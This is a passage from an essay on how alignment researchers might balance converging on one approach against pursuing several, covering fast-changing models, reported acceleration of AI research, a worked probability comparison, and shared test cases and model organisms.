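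The models that alignment researchers study also keep changing, whereas a fly geneticist in 1930 could repeat a cross from 1912 and expect the same result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A careful two-year study could end up describing models that hardly anyone still uses. Susceptibility to emergent misalignment may already be changing, since the two newest models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* were the least affected. An approach therefore has to keep passing its tests on new models, because earlier results can stop holding even when nobody made a mistake.

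The most serious difference is that some alignment failures may allow no second try. American geologists were wrong about continental drift for about forty years, but their error did not affect what they were studying. Complexity theorists relied on false assumptions and lost mainly time. If a company gives a much more capable system control over something important and the method for aligning it fails, people may not be able to correct the mistake. Bacon's maxim that truth comes out of error more readily than out of confusion is useful only when the error can be corrected. Researchers also cannot test a method on that system before it exists, and they disagree about how far results from weaker systems carry over. An optimist may think the problem is solved because of evidence that a pessimist considers irrelevant, and no experiment on today's models can fully settle their disagreement.

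The historical evidence is still useful because it shows how sensible people come to agree on something false, and that risk is the same whatever they are studying. But researchers can't use it to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the stakes were lower in every field in the comparison.

### Converging under time pressure

The main argument for converging early is that alignment researchers may run out of time. One commenter on the field's progress estimated that new fields take 30 or 40 years to mature. In November 2026, after examining internal data at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems that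 help with the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a calculation that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

This naive extrapolation could easily be wrong, and outsiders cannot fully check it. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, anyone who sees a reasonable chance that we have only a few years should worry about a field that spreads itself over twenty approaches and finishes none of them.

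Whether to concentrate depends largely on how much an approach suffers when it gets only part of the effort. Suppose approach A has a 50 percent chance of working if everyone pursues it. With half the effort, A has a 35 percent chance and approach B has a 30 percent chance. If the two would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.65 × 0.70 = 54.5 percent,

which is slightly better than putting everything into A. If half the effort gives only 20 and 15 percent, because neither project is large enough to succeed, the chance falls to 32 percent and concentrating is clearly better. Splitting the effort also loses much of its appeal if one false assumption would ruin both approaches. Nobody knows the real numbers for alignment. Concentration makes more sense for work that needs enormous training runs, and much less for experiments that a few people can do on a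 small model.

A shortage of time is a reason to make a decision, but it isn't evidence that the decision is right. It also makes a wrong choice more harmful, because researchers would have less time to notice and recover. This is a strong argument for diversity, along with the risk in Zollman's model that a group will abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. But diversity can also fail if rival camps never test their ideas against one another, as happened for decades in symbolic AI.

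Companies that release models need safeguards before the field agrees on a theory. They can adopt the ones that work best in current tests while researchers keep arguing about why those safeguards work. For example, an engineer can use a probe to catch harmful requests without taking a view on how networks represent ideas.

A reasonable middle course is for researchers to share tools and test cases while their theories compete. The phage group did this when it agreed to study the same seven viruses but left open what genes are made of. Alignment researchers would share model organisms (deliberately flawed models), open software and agreed ways to count errors. Each camp should contribute some of the tests, so that no approach faces only problems its supporters chose. Some of the flawed models should stay secret until the methods are final, as the test recordings did in DARPA's speech recognition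 contests. A few people should have secure support to keep working on the less popular approaches.

AI systems that can do research may make it easier to keep several approaches going, because one person with several agents can now pursue an idea that once needed a team. They might also make those approaches less independent, because if the same model does the work in every camp, its blind spots will affect all the results.

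The middle course has a drawback, because shared test cases influence what people study. Studying rats in boxes encouraged psychologists to overlook differences between species, and computer chess tournaments rewarded search more than insight. Alignment researchers would have to replace their test cases regularly. They will probably have to do this anyway, since the models those cases are supposed to represent change every few months.
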